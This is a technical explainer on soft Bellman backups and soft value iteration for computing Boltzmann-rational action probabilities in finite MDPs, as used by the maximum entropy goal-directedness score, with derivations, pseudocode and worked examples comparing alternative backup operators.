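# Soft Bellman backups for computing Boltzmann-rational policy likelihoods in finite MDPs

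## What is being computed, and why does a goal-directedness score need it?

Soft value iteration predicts how an imperfect decision-maker would act. Given a description of an environment and a goal, the algorithm assigns a probability to every action in every situation. Actions that serve the goal well get high probabilities, and mistakes get lower but nonzero ones. One step of the algorithm is called a soft Bellman backup. The decision-maker is usually called Boltzmann-rational, because its action probabilities resemble the Boltzmann distribution, an exponential distribution from physics. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have used the algorithm since 2010. In 2024 it also became the core of a score for goal-directedness. The better the algorithm's predictions fit what a system does, the higher the system scores.

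### The decision problem

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states and actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current state s, chooses an action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s. The horizon T is the number of steps. When T is finite, the best action can depend on how many steps are left, so *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) lets the policy depend on the time step as well as the state. When T is infinite, it uses the same policy at every step.

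Infinite-horizon problems usually include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, because the total reward could otherwise grow without bound. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) note in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, so γ = 0.9 caps it at 10. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as an independent probability of 1 − γ, at each step, that the agent permanently enters a "death" state with no reward.

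The utility of a run is the sum of its rewards, discounted where the problem is. A policy's expected utility is the average of that sum over the random transitions and the policy's own random choices:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The entropy of a choice, −Σ p log p with natural logarithms, measures how unpredictable the choice is. A fair choice between two actions has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, an 80/20 choice has 0.50, and a choice that is certain has 0. Causal entropy is the expected sum, over time steps, of the entropy of the agent's choice given its current state.

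The log-likelihood of an action under a model is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that action. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. The expected log-likelihood of a policy is the sum of these values over the time steps, averaged over the trajectories the policy produces.

### Goal-directedness as predictability

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this idea. It measures a policy's goal-directedness towards a utility function by how well we can predict the policy's actions if we assume the agent is pursuing that utility.

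The hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a goal has to allow for mistakes. A model of a flawless agent gives every mistake probability zero, so a single mistake makes its log-likelihood minus infinity. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a family of models, one for each level of expected utility that an agent could reach. Each model is the policy that reaches that level with the greatest causal entropy, which means it is otherwise as random as possible and adds no preferences beyond the utility function.

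In an MDP these are the soft-optimal policies π_β, and a single number, the rationality parameter β, picks out each one. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly, at β = ∞ it chooses optimally, and negative values favour worse actions. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the performance of the best predictor in the family, less that of uniform guessing:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

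Here π is the observed policy, |A| is the number of actions, and the sum runs over a fixed number of decisions without discounting.

A raw log-likelihood is hard to interpret because it is never positive and it drops as the number of actions grows, whatever the agent does. Uniform guessing scores −0.69 on a choice between two actions and −1.39 on a choice among four. Subtracting this baseline makes a score of zero mean that the utility function predicts no better than chance. The result is a log-likelihood ratio, which MacDermott and colleagues interpret as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one.

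The score is at least zero because the maximum is taken over a family that includes uniform choice (β = 0). It is at most log |A| per decision because no log-probability is greater than 0. A uniform policy scores zero. A policy reaches the upper bound if it is the only optimal one, but ties can lower the score. For example, suppose two of three doors have equally good cheese behind them, and a mouse always takes the first of those two. The best prediction in the family splits the probability evenly between the two good doors, so the score is log 3 − log 2 ≈ 0.41, below the bound of log 3 ≈ 1.10. The bound also grows with the number of decisions, so scores from problems of different sizes are not directly comparable.

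### A mouse with one decision

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the score with a mouse at the centre of a small grid. Cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees where it is before making a single move. The mouse receives +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

With a single decision, the soft-optimal policy is just a softmax: each action's probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). The model mouse therefore approaches with probability

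$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}}$$

which equals 0.8 when e^{2β} = 4, that is, when β = log 2. No other β predicts the real mouse better. The expected log-likelihood is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, the baseline is log ½ = −0.69, and the score is 0.19. (That β and the baseline both involve log 2 is an accident of the numbers.) Other mice come out as follows.

| Probability of approaching | Best β | Expected log-likelihood | Uniform baseline | MEG |
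|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | ∞ | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | log 2 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −log 2 | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |

A score of 0.19 from one trial is weak evidence, but scores add across independent trials. Ten trials give a total of 1.9, or odds of roughly 7 to 1 for imperfect cheese-seeking over coin-flipping. For the mouse that never errs, ten trials give odds of 1,024 to 1.

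In the bottom row, a mouse that mostly avoids the cheese scores as high as one that mostly finds it, because a negative β predicts its behavior equally well. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because avoiding cheese so reliably isn't accidental either. They note that anyone who dislikes it can put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than random.

The score also measures only the predictability that the utility function explains. Suppose the mouse approaches with probability 0.9 when the cheese is on the left and 0.7 when it is on the right. Its behaviour is more predictable than that of the steady 0.8 mouse, but the extra predictability comes from a bias towards the left that has nothing to do with wanting cheese, so the best β is still log 2 and the score is still 0.19.

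In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider a different case, a grid with no cheese. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the family of Boltzmann-rational policies shrinks to uniform choice and every mouse scores 0. They grant this, but point out that 0 is also the highest score available, so the score cannot distinguish an indifferent mouse from one that wants cheese it cannot get. They are right, and this is a good reason to treat MEG as a measure of evidence and not as a detector of desires. They also ask how finely to describe a goal (this cheese, or any cheese?). The computation cannot settle that question, because the utility function is one of its inputs.

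*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "goal-directedness" for a different quantity, an agent's performance relative to what its capabilities would allow.

### Why several decisions need more than a softmax

In the one-step problem, the environment alone determines each action's expected utility, but when there are several decisions, the first action's expected utility also depends on what the agent does next.

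Now suppose the cheese is two squares away, and the mouse earns +1 if it steps towards the cheese both times and −1 otherwise. β is still log 2. A flawed shortcut rates each first step by the best outcome it could still lead to, +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one, and applies the softmax to those ratings. The mouse then steps correctly with probability 0.8 each time and gets the cheese on 64% of runs.

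Gleave and Toyer show that when transitions are deterministic, the maximum entropy policy instead gives each complete run a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). Of the four possible runs here, the successful one has weight 2 and the three failures have weight ½ each, for a total of 3.5. So the mouse gets the cheese with probability 2/3.5, about 57%, and its first step is correct with probability 2.5/3.5, about 71%.

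Two things lower the probability that the mouse's first step is correct. The mouse will go wrong a fifth of the time on the second step, so a correct first step is worth less than +1. After a wrong first step, both continuations fail equally, so the mouse can choose between them at random. Under a criterion that rewards entropy, that randomness raises the value of the wrong step.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which only the second effect operates. Three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share the first branch and separate at a second fork. The shortcut splits probability evenly at each fork, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%, while the maximum entropy model gives each a third. On recorded taxi trips, the maximum entropy model's average log-probability was −6.85 per trip, compared with −7.91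 for a model built on the shortcut.

Listing every run is impractical beyond toy cases, since 30 binary choices already produce over a billion runs. Random transitions also break the simple proportionality. Soft value iteration avoids the list by working backwards from the last step and storing one number for each state, which accounts for the agent's possible later mistakes and the choices still open to it.

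### Where the method comes from

The taxi study belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. This problem is ambiguous because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity in 2008 by choosing the most random distribution over routes that matched the drivers' average use of road types and turns. This suited a road network, where actions have predictable outcomes.

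For random transitions, the earlier maximum-entropy method was only an approximation. It in effect let the model agent choose its next state, with log P(s′ | s, a) added to the reward as a penalty. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) removed this flaw by maximising causal entropy, which conditions each choice only on what the agent has seen so far. The resulting recursion takes a log-sum-exp over the agent's actions and an ordinary average over next states, which the agent doesn't control. The paper also proves that the resulting policy has the smallest worst-case log-loss among predictors given only the matched averages and the transition probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) builds on the same principle.

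Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the utility function that best explains some behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues instead fix the utility function and measure how well it explains the behaviour. Inserting a known utility function into the older model fails because that model has no separate β. Doubling every reward therefore sharpens its predictions, even though the goal is unchanged. For the mouse that never errs, the expected log-likelihood would improve from −0.13 to −0.018, while for the 0.8 mouse it would worsen from −0.53 to −0.82. When β is free to vary, doubling the rewards halves the best β and leaves the predicted policy and the score unchanged.

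## How does a soft Bellman backup turn rewards into action probabilities?

Take an agent with one decision left. Each action a has a known expected value v_a, and nothing the agent does afterwards matters. Of all the ways of choosing at random that reach a given average value, the soft-optimal one has the most entropy. A constrained problem like this gets easier with a price on the constraint, so that the agent maximises a single sum:

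$$\beta\sum_a p_a v_a + H(p)$$

Here p_a is the probability of action a, H(p) is the entropy of the action distribution, and the rationality parameter β is how much entropy the agent will give up for one more unit of value. If β is negative, the agent gives up entropy to get less value.

### One state

Write x_a for β v_a. The largest possible value of the sum is

$$W=\log\sum_a e^{x_a},\qquad\text{reached only by}\qquad q_a=\frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}=e^{x_a-W}.$$

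The first expression is the log-sum-exp and the second is the softmax. (Some papers, including the 2010 paper on maximum causal entropy, use "softmax" for the log-sum-exp, which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

The proof takes a few lines. By the definition of q, x_a = W + log q_a. Substituting this for x_a gives, for any probabilities p,

$$\sum_a p_a x_a-\sum_a p_a\log p_a \;=\; W-\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}.$$

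The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. So W is the maximum over all choices of p, and only p = q attains it.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same result with Lagrange multipliers. The advantages of the divergence version here are that it shows exactly how much any other choice loses and that it plainly doesn't depend on the sign of β.

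We can check this with the 0.8 mouse, whose best β is log 2. Its two exponentials are 2 and ½, so W is log(2 + ½) ≈ 0.916. The scaled expected value is 0.6 × log 2 ≈ 0.416 and the entropy is about 0.500, which also add up to 0.916.

Taking the logarithm of q gives log q_a = x_a − W, so an action's log-probability takes one subtraction once the backup has computed x_a and W. Nachum and colleagues stress that this holds for every action separately, not just on average, and that, conversely, if x_a − log p_a is the same for every action, then p is the optimum. Checking that this difference is the same across actions is therefore a quick way to test an implementation.

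### Several decisions

When more decisions follow, an action's value depends on the agent's own later choices. Gleave and Toyer deal with this by differentiating the whole objective (total reward plus causal entropy, both discounted at the same rate) with respect to the probability of each action in each state at each time step. Their reward is a weighted sum of features. If the utility function is the only feature, its weight is β, which is how MacDermott and colleagues use the result. Setting the derivative to zero gives

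$$\pi_t(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\big(\beta r(s_k,a_k)-\log\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]\Big).$$

The average of −log π_k is the entropy of the choice at step k, so the exponent adds up all future entropy and scaled reward. The formula isn't much use in this form because it still runs over every trajectory and requires the later policy, which is also unknown.

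Working backwards solves both problems. At the last step, the inner sum is empty, so the formula reduces to the one-state softmax with x = βr. One step earlier, the inner sum covers one future decision. Its expected value in each possible next state s′ is the expected scaled reward plus the entropy of the softmax choice there, which equals W(s′) by the one-state result. The same substitution works at every earlier step.

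MacDermott and colleagues state the resulting recursion in terms of a soft Q-function, which is the value of taking an action now and choosing softly from then on. For the last step it is just the expected reward. Before that,

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{t+1}(s',a')\big)\Big],\qquad \pi_t(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q_t(s,a)\big).$$

When the reward also depends on the next state, r(s, a) stands for its average over next states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the soft Q-function depends on such a reward only through that average.

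In the formal MDP definition of MacDermott and colleagues, the utility at each step depends only on the current state. The final action therefore doesn't affect utility, so the model gives every option equal probability at that step and the action adds nothing to the score. For the final action to count, the reward has to depend on that action or on the state it leads to.

### Why this is the right family of policies

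A zero derivative doesn't prove a maximum, and Gleave and Toyer note that the original constrained problem is not convex in general. The divergence identity closes the gap. Apply it in every state that some other policy π′ visits, and add up the results. The W terms cancel between neighbouring time steps, which leaves

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]+H(\pi')=\mathbb{E}[W_0(s_0)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,D\big(\pi'_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\beta,t}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

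where U is the utility of a run, H is the causal entropy and D is the divergence. Every other policy falls short of the soft-optimal one by the total of its divergences from it.

Most of the central theorem in MacDermott and colleagues (their Theorem 5.1) follows from this. The theorem states that each attainable level of expected utility has exactly one maximum entropy policy, and that this policy is soft-optimal for some β. Suppose π_β reaches expected utility u. Any different policy that also reaches u has the same first term on the left but a smaller total, so its entropy must be smaller. As β goes from very negative to very large, the expected utility of π_β moves continuously from near the worst attainable level to near the best. Some finite β therefore reaches every level strictly in between. The two extremes themselves need an infinite β. (Strictly, "exactly one" ignores states that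 the agent can never reach, where the action probabilities make no difference.)

### The scaled form

The recursion above divides by β and then multiplies by it again one step later. Multiplying the whole thing by β removes both operations. With x = βQ, and W equal to β times the soft value of a state,

$$x(s,a)=\beta\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[W(s')],\qquad W(s)=\log\sum_a e^{x(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{\,x(s,a)-W(s)}.$$

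With a finite horizon, x, W and π also have a time index, and W is 0 after the last decision. This is close to the form Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. They wrote W as log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the action probabilities sum to one, and did not divide by a separate β.

β and the reward now enter only as a product, which makes it plain why rescaling the rewards only rescales the best β. MacDermott and colleagues, who work with the unscaled form, need a proof by induction for this.

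The recursion for W also needs no special case at β = 0. The rewards drop out, so every state with n decisions left has W = n log |A|. All actions then tie, and the policy is uniform. The unscaled recursion divides by zero at β = 0, so MacDermott and colleagues have to define that policy separately. Its values can also become very large when β is close to zero. For example, at β = 0.001, a state with two zero-reward actions has an unscaled soft value of 693.

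This relies on every state having the same number of actions and every run having the same number of decisions. Code that lets a run stop early and gives the finished run W = 0 breaks the second condition. Suppose one action ends the run and the other leads to one more two-way choice, with no rewards anywhere. At β = 0 the recursion then assigns probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 to the second action, because more choices follow it. The fix is to continue the finished run until the horizon in an absorbing state, one the agent can't leave, with the full set of actions and no reward. The extra decisions there are uniform under every β.

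The one-state proof does not depend on the sign of x, so it also holds for negative β. Dividing W by a negative β turns the soft maximum into a soft minimum. Sun (2021) derives this version directly for an agent that minimises costs in *Note on Maximum Entropy RL and Soft Value Iteration*, where the value of a state is −log Σ exp(−Q). Replacing the rewards with costs and setting β = −1 gives the same policy.

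For a finite horizon, the whole computation is a single pass from the last step to the first:

```
input: transitions P, rewards r, β, γ, horizon T
W[s] = 0 for every state s
for t = T-1 down to 0:
    for every state s:
        for every action a:
            x[s,a] = β * r[s,a] + γ * sum over s' of P[s'|s,a] * W[s']
        W_new[s] = log(sum over a of exp(x[s,a]))
        for every action a:
            π[t,s,a] = exp(x[s,a] - W_new[s])
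    W = W_new
return π
```

The new values go into a separate array because the update for every state at step t must use the values from step t + 1. If the updates overwrote W in place, some of them would use a mixture of values from both steps.

With an infinite horizon and γ < 1 there is no last step to start from. The computation instead repeats the same sweep until the values settle, and returns one policy for all time steps:

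```
input: transitions P, rewards r, β, γ < 1, tolerance
W[s] = 0 for every state s
repeat:
    for every state s and action a:
        x[s,a] = β * r[s,a] + γ * sum over s' of P[s'|s,a] * W[s']
    W_new[s] = log(sum over a of exp(x[s,a])) for every state s
    change = largest absolute difference between W_new and W
    W = W_new
until change < tolerance
π[s,a] = exp(x[s,a] - W[s]) for every state s and action a
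return π
```

Nachum and colleagues prove that these values have exactly one fixed point when γ < 1, and that it equals the highest achievable total of discounted reward and entropy. The starting values therefore affect how long the values take to converge, but not the result. On the last line, x and W come from the same sweep, so the probabilities sum to one even if the values haven't fully converged. Both listings compute the log-sum-exp naively, which can overflow when β or the rewards are large.

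### A two-step example

An agent chooses between "go", which leads to state A, and "stay", which leads to state B. Neither move earns a reward. At A, the agent chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. At B, both actions are worth 0. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

The last step comes first. At A the two exponentials are e and 1, so W(A) = log(e + 1) = 1.313. At B both are 1, so W(B) = log 2 = 0.693. These two numbers are all that the first step needs. Since neither first move has a reward of its own, x(go) = 1.313 and x(stay) = 0.693, and the probability of "go" is

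$$\frac{e^{1.313}}{e^{1.313}+e^{0.693}}=\frac{e+1}{e+3}=0.650.$$

W(A) is the sum of the agent's expected reward and its entropy. At A the agent takes the better action with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731, so its expected reward is 0.731, its entropy is 0.582, and W(A) = 1.313. At B its expected reward is 0 and its entropy is at its maximum, 0.693. Choosing "go" therefore raises expected reward by 0.731 and reduces entropy by 0.111. The difference, 0.620, is the logarithm of the odds in favour of "go".

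The transitions here are deterministic, so each complete path should have probability proportional to exp(β × return). Four paths exist: one with return 1 and three with return 0. The best path has probability e/(e + 3) = 0.475, which matches 0.650 × 0.731. Repeating the two backups with other values of β gives:

| β | W(A) | W(B) | Probability of "go" | Probability of the better action at A | Probability of the best path |
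|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.406 | 0.269 | 0.109 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.731 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.881 | 0.711 |

Raising β from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the best path by half. The agent errs less at A, which also makes going to A worth more.

Random transitions change one line of the calculation. Suppose "go" reaches A only half the time and otherwise reaches B. Then x(go) is the plain average of 1.313 and 0.693, which is 1.003, and the probability of "go" drops to 0.577. The older maximum-entropy method instead averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm, which gives a probability of 0.588. This is an error because it treats chance outcomes as partly up to the agent.

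### Why more good continuations raise a state's value

A second equally good action leaves the maximum in an ordinary Bellman backup unchanged, but it raises the value in a soft backup by log 2. More generally, k equally good actions with scaled value x give W = x + log k. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that the log-sum-exp is always at least the largest entry and at most log |A| above it. These increases can build up over time, since W(s) includes the increases from all the states that follow.

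Economists arrived at the same formula from a different model, which Kang proves equivalent. In their model, the agent always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that an outside observer can't see. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a standard model for the largest of many random draws) with mean zero and unit scale, then the expected value of the best option is exactly the log-sum-exp, and the probability that an option is the best is its softmax probability. More options raise the value because the best of more draws tends to be higher, even if every option is equally good on average.

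The bonus can outweigh the reward. Suppose every state offers four actions. At C, one action is worth 1 and the other three are worth −10, while at D all four are worth 0. An agent that never errs picks C over D. At β = 1, C has W = 1.00 and D has W = log 4 = 1.39, so the soft-optimal agent chooses D with probability 0.60. At β = 2, W rises to 2.00 for C and stays at 1.39 for D, so the probability of choosing D falls to 0.35. The agent's preference switches from D to C at β ≈ log 4.

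This makes more sense if W is read as an aid to prediction than as a measure of how desirable a state is. Someone who knows only that an agent does moderately well should spread probability over all the ways of doing moderately well, and D offers four of them while C offers one. This is a drawback for a modeller who doesn't want to predict a preference for keeping options open, and no finite, positive β removes it completely.

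### Reward changes that leave the probabilities alone

Some changes to the rewards have no effect on the policy at any β. The best-known is potential-based reward shaping, which reinforcement learning researchers use to give an agent intermediate hints. It assigns a potential Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves.

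Over a whole run, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the discounted total of the added terms is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero at the end, the added terms shift the utility of every run from s_0 by −Φ(s_0), whatever actions the agent takes.

The backup shows the same thing state by state. Suppose the scaled value of every next state has fallen by exactly β times its potential, so that W′(s′) = W(s′) − βΦ(s′). Then

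$$x'(s,a)=\beta r(s,a)+\beta\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\beta\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[W(s')-\beta\Phi(s')\big]=x(s,a)-\beta\Phi(s).$$

For every action in state s, x drops by βΦ(s). The log-sum-exp drops by the same amount, so W′(s) = W(s) − βΦ(s). The difference x′ − W′ therefore equals x − W, and the action probabilities don't change. Gleave and Toyer prove this for the infinite-horizon case at β = 1.

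In the two-step example, suppose A has potential 5 and every other state has potential 0. The reward for "go" becomes 5, and the rewards at A fall from 1 and 0 to −4 and −5. W(A) falls to −3.687, so x(go) is 5 − 3.687 = 1.313, and "go" still has probability 0.650.

With a finite horizon, the backward pass starts from W = 0, but the argument needs W′ = −βΦ at that point, so Φ must be zero there. Skalse and colleagues include this condition in their definition by requiring zero potential in terminal states. A potential that varies with time also works, as long as it reaches zero after the last decision. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) credits Devlin and Kudenko with the time-dependent version, for ordinary optimal policies. If the potential isn't zero at the end, shaping in effect adds a bonus for finishing in high-potential states, which changes the goal.

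Shaping is also essentially the only freedom there is. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a fixed positive β, two reward functions give the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by shaping, or by changes that leave each action's average reward the same. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write out the full set of compatible rewards for the discounted case:

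$$r(s,a)=f(s)+\tfrac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[f(s')],$$

where f is any function of the state. This is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward, with f as the soft value. Each choice of f gives a different reward function, and all of them produce the policy π.

Ordinary optimal policies are less sensitive to changes in reward than soft-optimal ones. In the two-step example, lowering the worse reward at A from 0 to −5 doesn't affect a perfect agent, which never takes that action. A soft-optimal agent sometimes does, so W(A) falls from 1.313 to 1.002, and the probability of "go" falls from 0.650 to 0.577 at β = 1. A utility function for a goal-directedness score therefore has to represent accurately how bad the bad outcomes are, as well as which outcome is best.

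## Would a different backup give the same probabilities?

A different backup usually gives different probabilities. Several well-known procedures turn values into action probabilities with a softmax, and authors use "Boltzmann-rational" for the results of more than one of them, but the procedures differ in the value they carry back from later states. In the scaled notation, each computes x(s, a) for every action and chooses with probability proportional to exp(x). The table shows the value each then passes back and the probability of "go" in the two-step example at β = 1. In the last column, "go" reaches A only half the time and otherwise reaches B.

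| Procedure | Value passed back from a state | "Go" always reaches A | "Go" reaches A half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft backup | log of the sum of exp(x) | 0.650 | 0.577 |
| Hard backup, one softmax at the end | largest x (for positive β) | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| Softmax-weighted average | average of x under the softmax | 0.675 | 0.590 |
| Mellowmax | log of the mean of exp(x) | 0.650 | 0.577 |
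| Path-based maximum entropy | log of the sum of exp(x), but with chance outcomes averaged inside the exponential | 0.650 | 0.588 |

### Hard backups followed by one softmax

The first alternative runs ordinary value iteration to the end and only then adds mistakes:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],\qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}.$$

This is the usual likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a probability distribution over reward functions from observed actions. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to the earliest version of the method (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the same formula, and so does *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also averages the softmax over its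 uncertainty about Q*.

The term "Boltzmann rationality" can mislead. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reserves it for the softmax of the ordinary optimal Q-function and treats causal entropy maximisation, which produces the soft-optimal policies, as a separate model. Readers can tell which model a paper means by checking which Q-function is in the exponent.

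An agent of this kind can err now but assumes it will never err again. It values A at the full 1 and B at 0, so it chooses "go" with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. This is the same as the flawed shortcut from the two-square cheese problem.

Q* doesn't depend on β, so one planning run works for every β. The model based on Q* also always ranks actions by their optimal value. In the earlier choice between C (one good action and three terrible ones) and D (four neutral ones), it picks C with probability 0.73 at β = 1, compared with 0.40 for the soft-optimal agent. Someone who thinks the soft-optimal agent's preference for open options is an artefact might well prefer the model based on Q*.

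MEG does not use the hard-backup family of policies. In the two-step example at β = 1, the hard-backup policy has an expected reward of 0.534 and a causal entropy of 1.194. The soft-optimal policy with β ≈ 1.24 has the same expected reward but an entropy of 1.202, so the hard-backup policy does not have the highest entropy possible for its expected reward. Its MEG is 0.184, but a program that used the hard-backup family by mistake would fit it perfectly and report 0.192.

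That error is small, but negative β can produce a large one. Change the rewards at A to 1 and −10, and suppose the observed agent always goes to A and takes the −10. No policy does worse, so soft-optimal policies approach it as β goes to minus infinity, and it gets the maximum score of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39. The hard backup rates A by its best action, so a negative β steers the model away from A. Its best compromise is β ≈ −0.27, with a score of 0.50. (Using the minimum in place of the maximum whenever β is negative repairs this particular case.)

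### Backing up the softmax-weighted average

A more careful agent would anticipate its own later mistakes. The obvious way to model this is to value each state at the average its own softmax policy would earn:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a),\qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

A is then worth 0.731 and "go" has probability 0.675. The agent allows for its mistakes but attaches no value to randomness. Reinforcement learning researchers use this operator as a smoother replacement for the maximum. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) notes that the operator reduces the maximum's tendency to overestimate noisy values.

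The backward pass gives one definite answer with a finite horizon, but may not with an infinite one. The convergence proof for discounted problems requires the operator to be a non-expansion, meaning that it never increases the distance between two sets of values. The maximum and the log-sum-exp are both non-expansions. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives an example in which the weighted average is not, and can have several fixed points.

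Two actions are enough to show the failure. If their values are 2.4 and 0 and β = 1, raising the higher value by 0.1 raises the Boltzmann-weighted average by 0.11, because the better action also gains weight. With a discount factor close to 1, the discounted increase is still more than 0.1.

For a full example, consider a single state with two actions. "Stay" earns 0.2 and returns to the same state, while "leave" earns nothing and ends the run. With γ = 0.98 and β = 1, the value V has to satisfy

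$$V=\frac{q\,e^{q}}{e^{q}+1},\qquad q=0.2+0.98\,V.$$

This backup has three solutions, with values of about 0.325, 2.85 and 9.98 and probabilities of staying of 0.63, 0.95 and 0.99995. Each is self-fulfilling, because the longer an agent expects to stay, the more it loses by leaving. Iteration from V = 0 ends at the first solution and iteration from V = 10 ends at the last. The likelihood therefore depends on the starting values. One observed "leave" has log-probability −0.99 under the first solution and about −10 under the last. The soft backup has a single solution here, with a probability of staying of 0.61. In that calculation, the finished run continues in an absorbing state with two actions.

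Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, find a related mismatch in A3C, a widely used learning algorithm. A3C rewards the policy for entropy but leaves that entropy out of the values, so its objective changes between iterations. They know of no proof that A3C converges and believe that it does not.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) raises another objection to the plain average, which applies at any horizon. Adding an option can make the agent worse off. If A offered only the action worth 1, its value would be 1. Adding the action worth 0 lowers that value to 0.731 under the plain average but raises it to 1.313 under the soft backup. Pitis derives the soft backup from axioms, and the plain average violates the one that ties an action's probability to the value the agent would lose without it. The weight of this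 objection depends on whether an agent should value having a choice, which Pitis treats as a design decision. MEG requires maximum entropy by definition, which commits it to the soft backup.

### Mellowmax

Asadi and Littman proposed mellowmax as a better-behaved replacement for the weighted average. It is the log-sum-exp with a mean in place of the sum:

$$\frac1\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

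In scaled form, mellowmax is the log-sum-exp W minus log |A|. Subtracting the same constant from two sets of values doesn't change the distance between them, so mellowmax is a non-expansion, as the log-sum-exp is.

The policy is usually unchanged as well. Suppose every state has |A| actions and n decisions remain. Mellowmax has then lowered every state's scaled value by the same amount,

$$(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1})\log|A|,$$

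or by log |A|/(1 − γ) with an infinite horizon. All the x values in a state shift together, and a softmax ignores a common shift. In the two-step example, the values of A and B fall from 1.313 and 0.693 to 0.620 and 0, and "go" still has probability 0.650.

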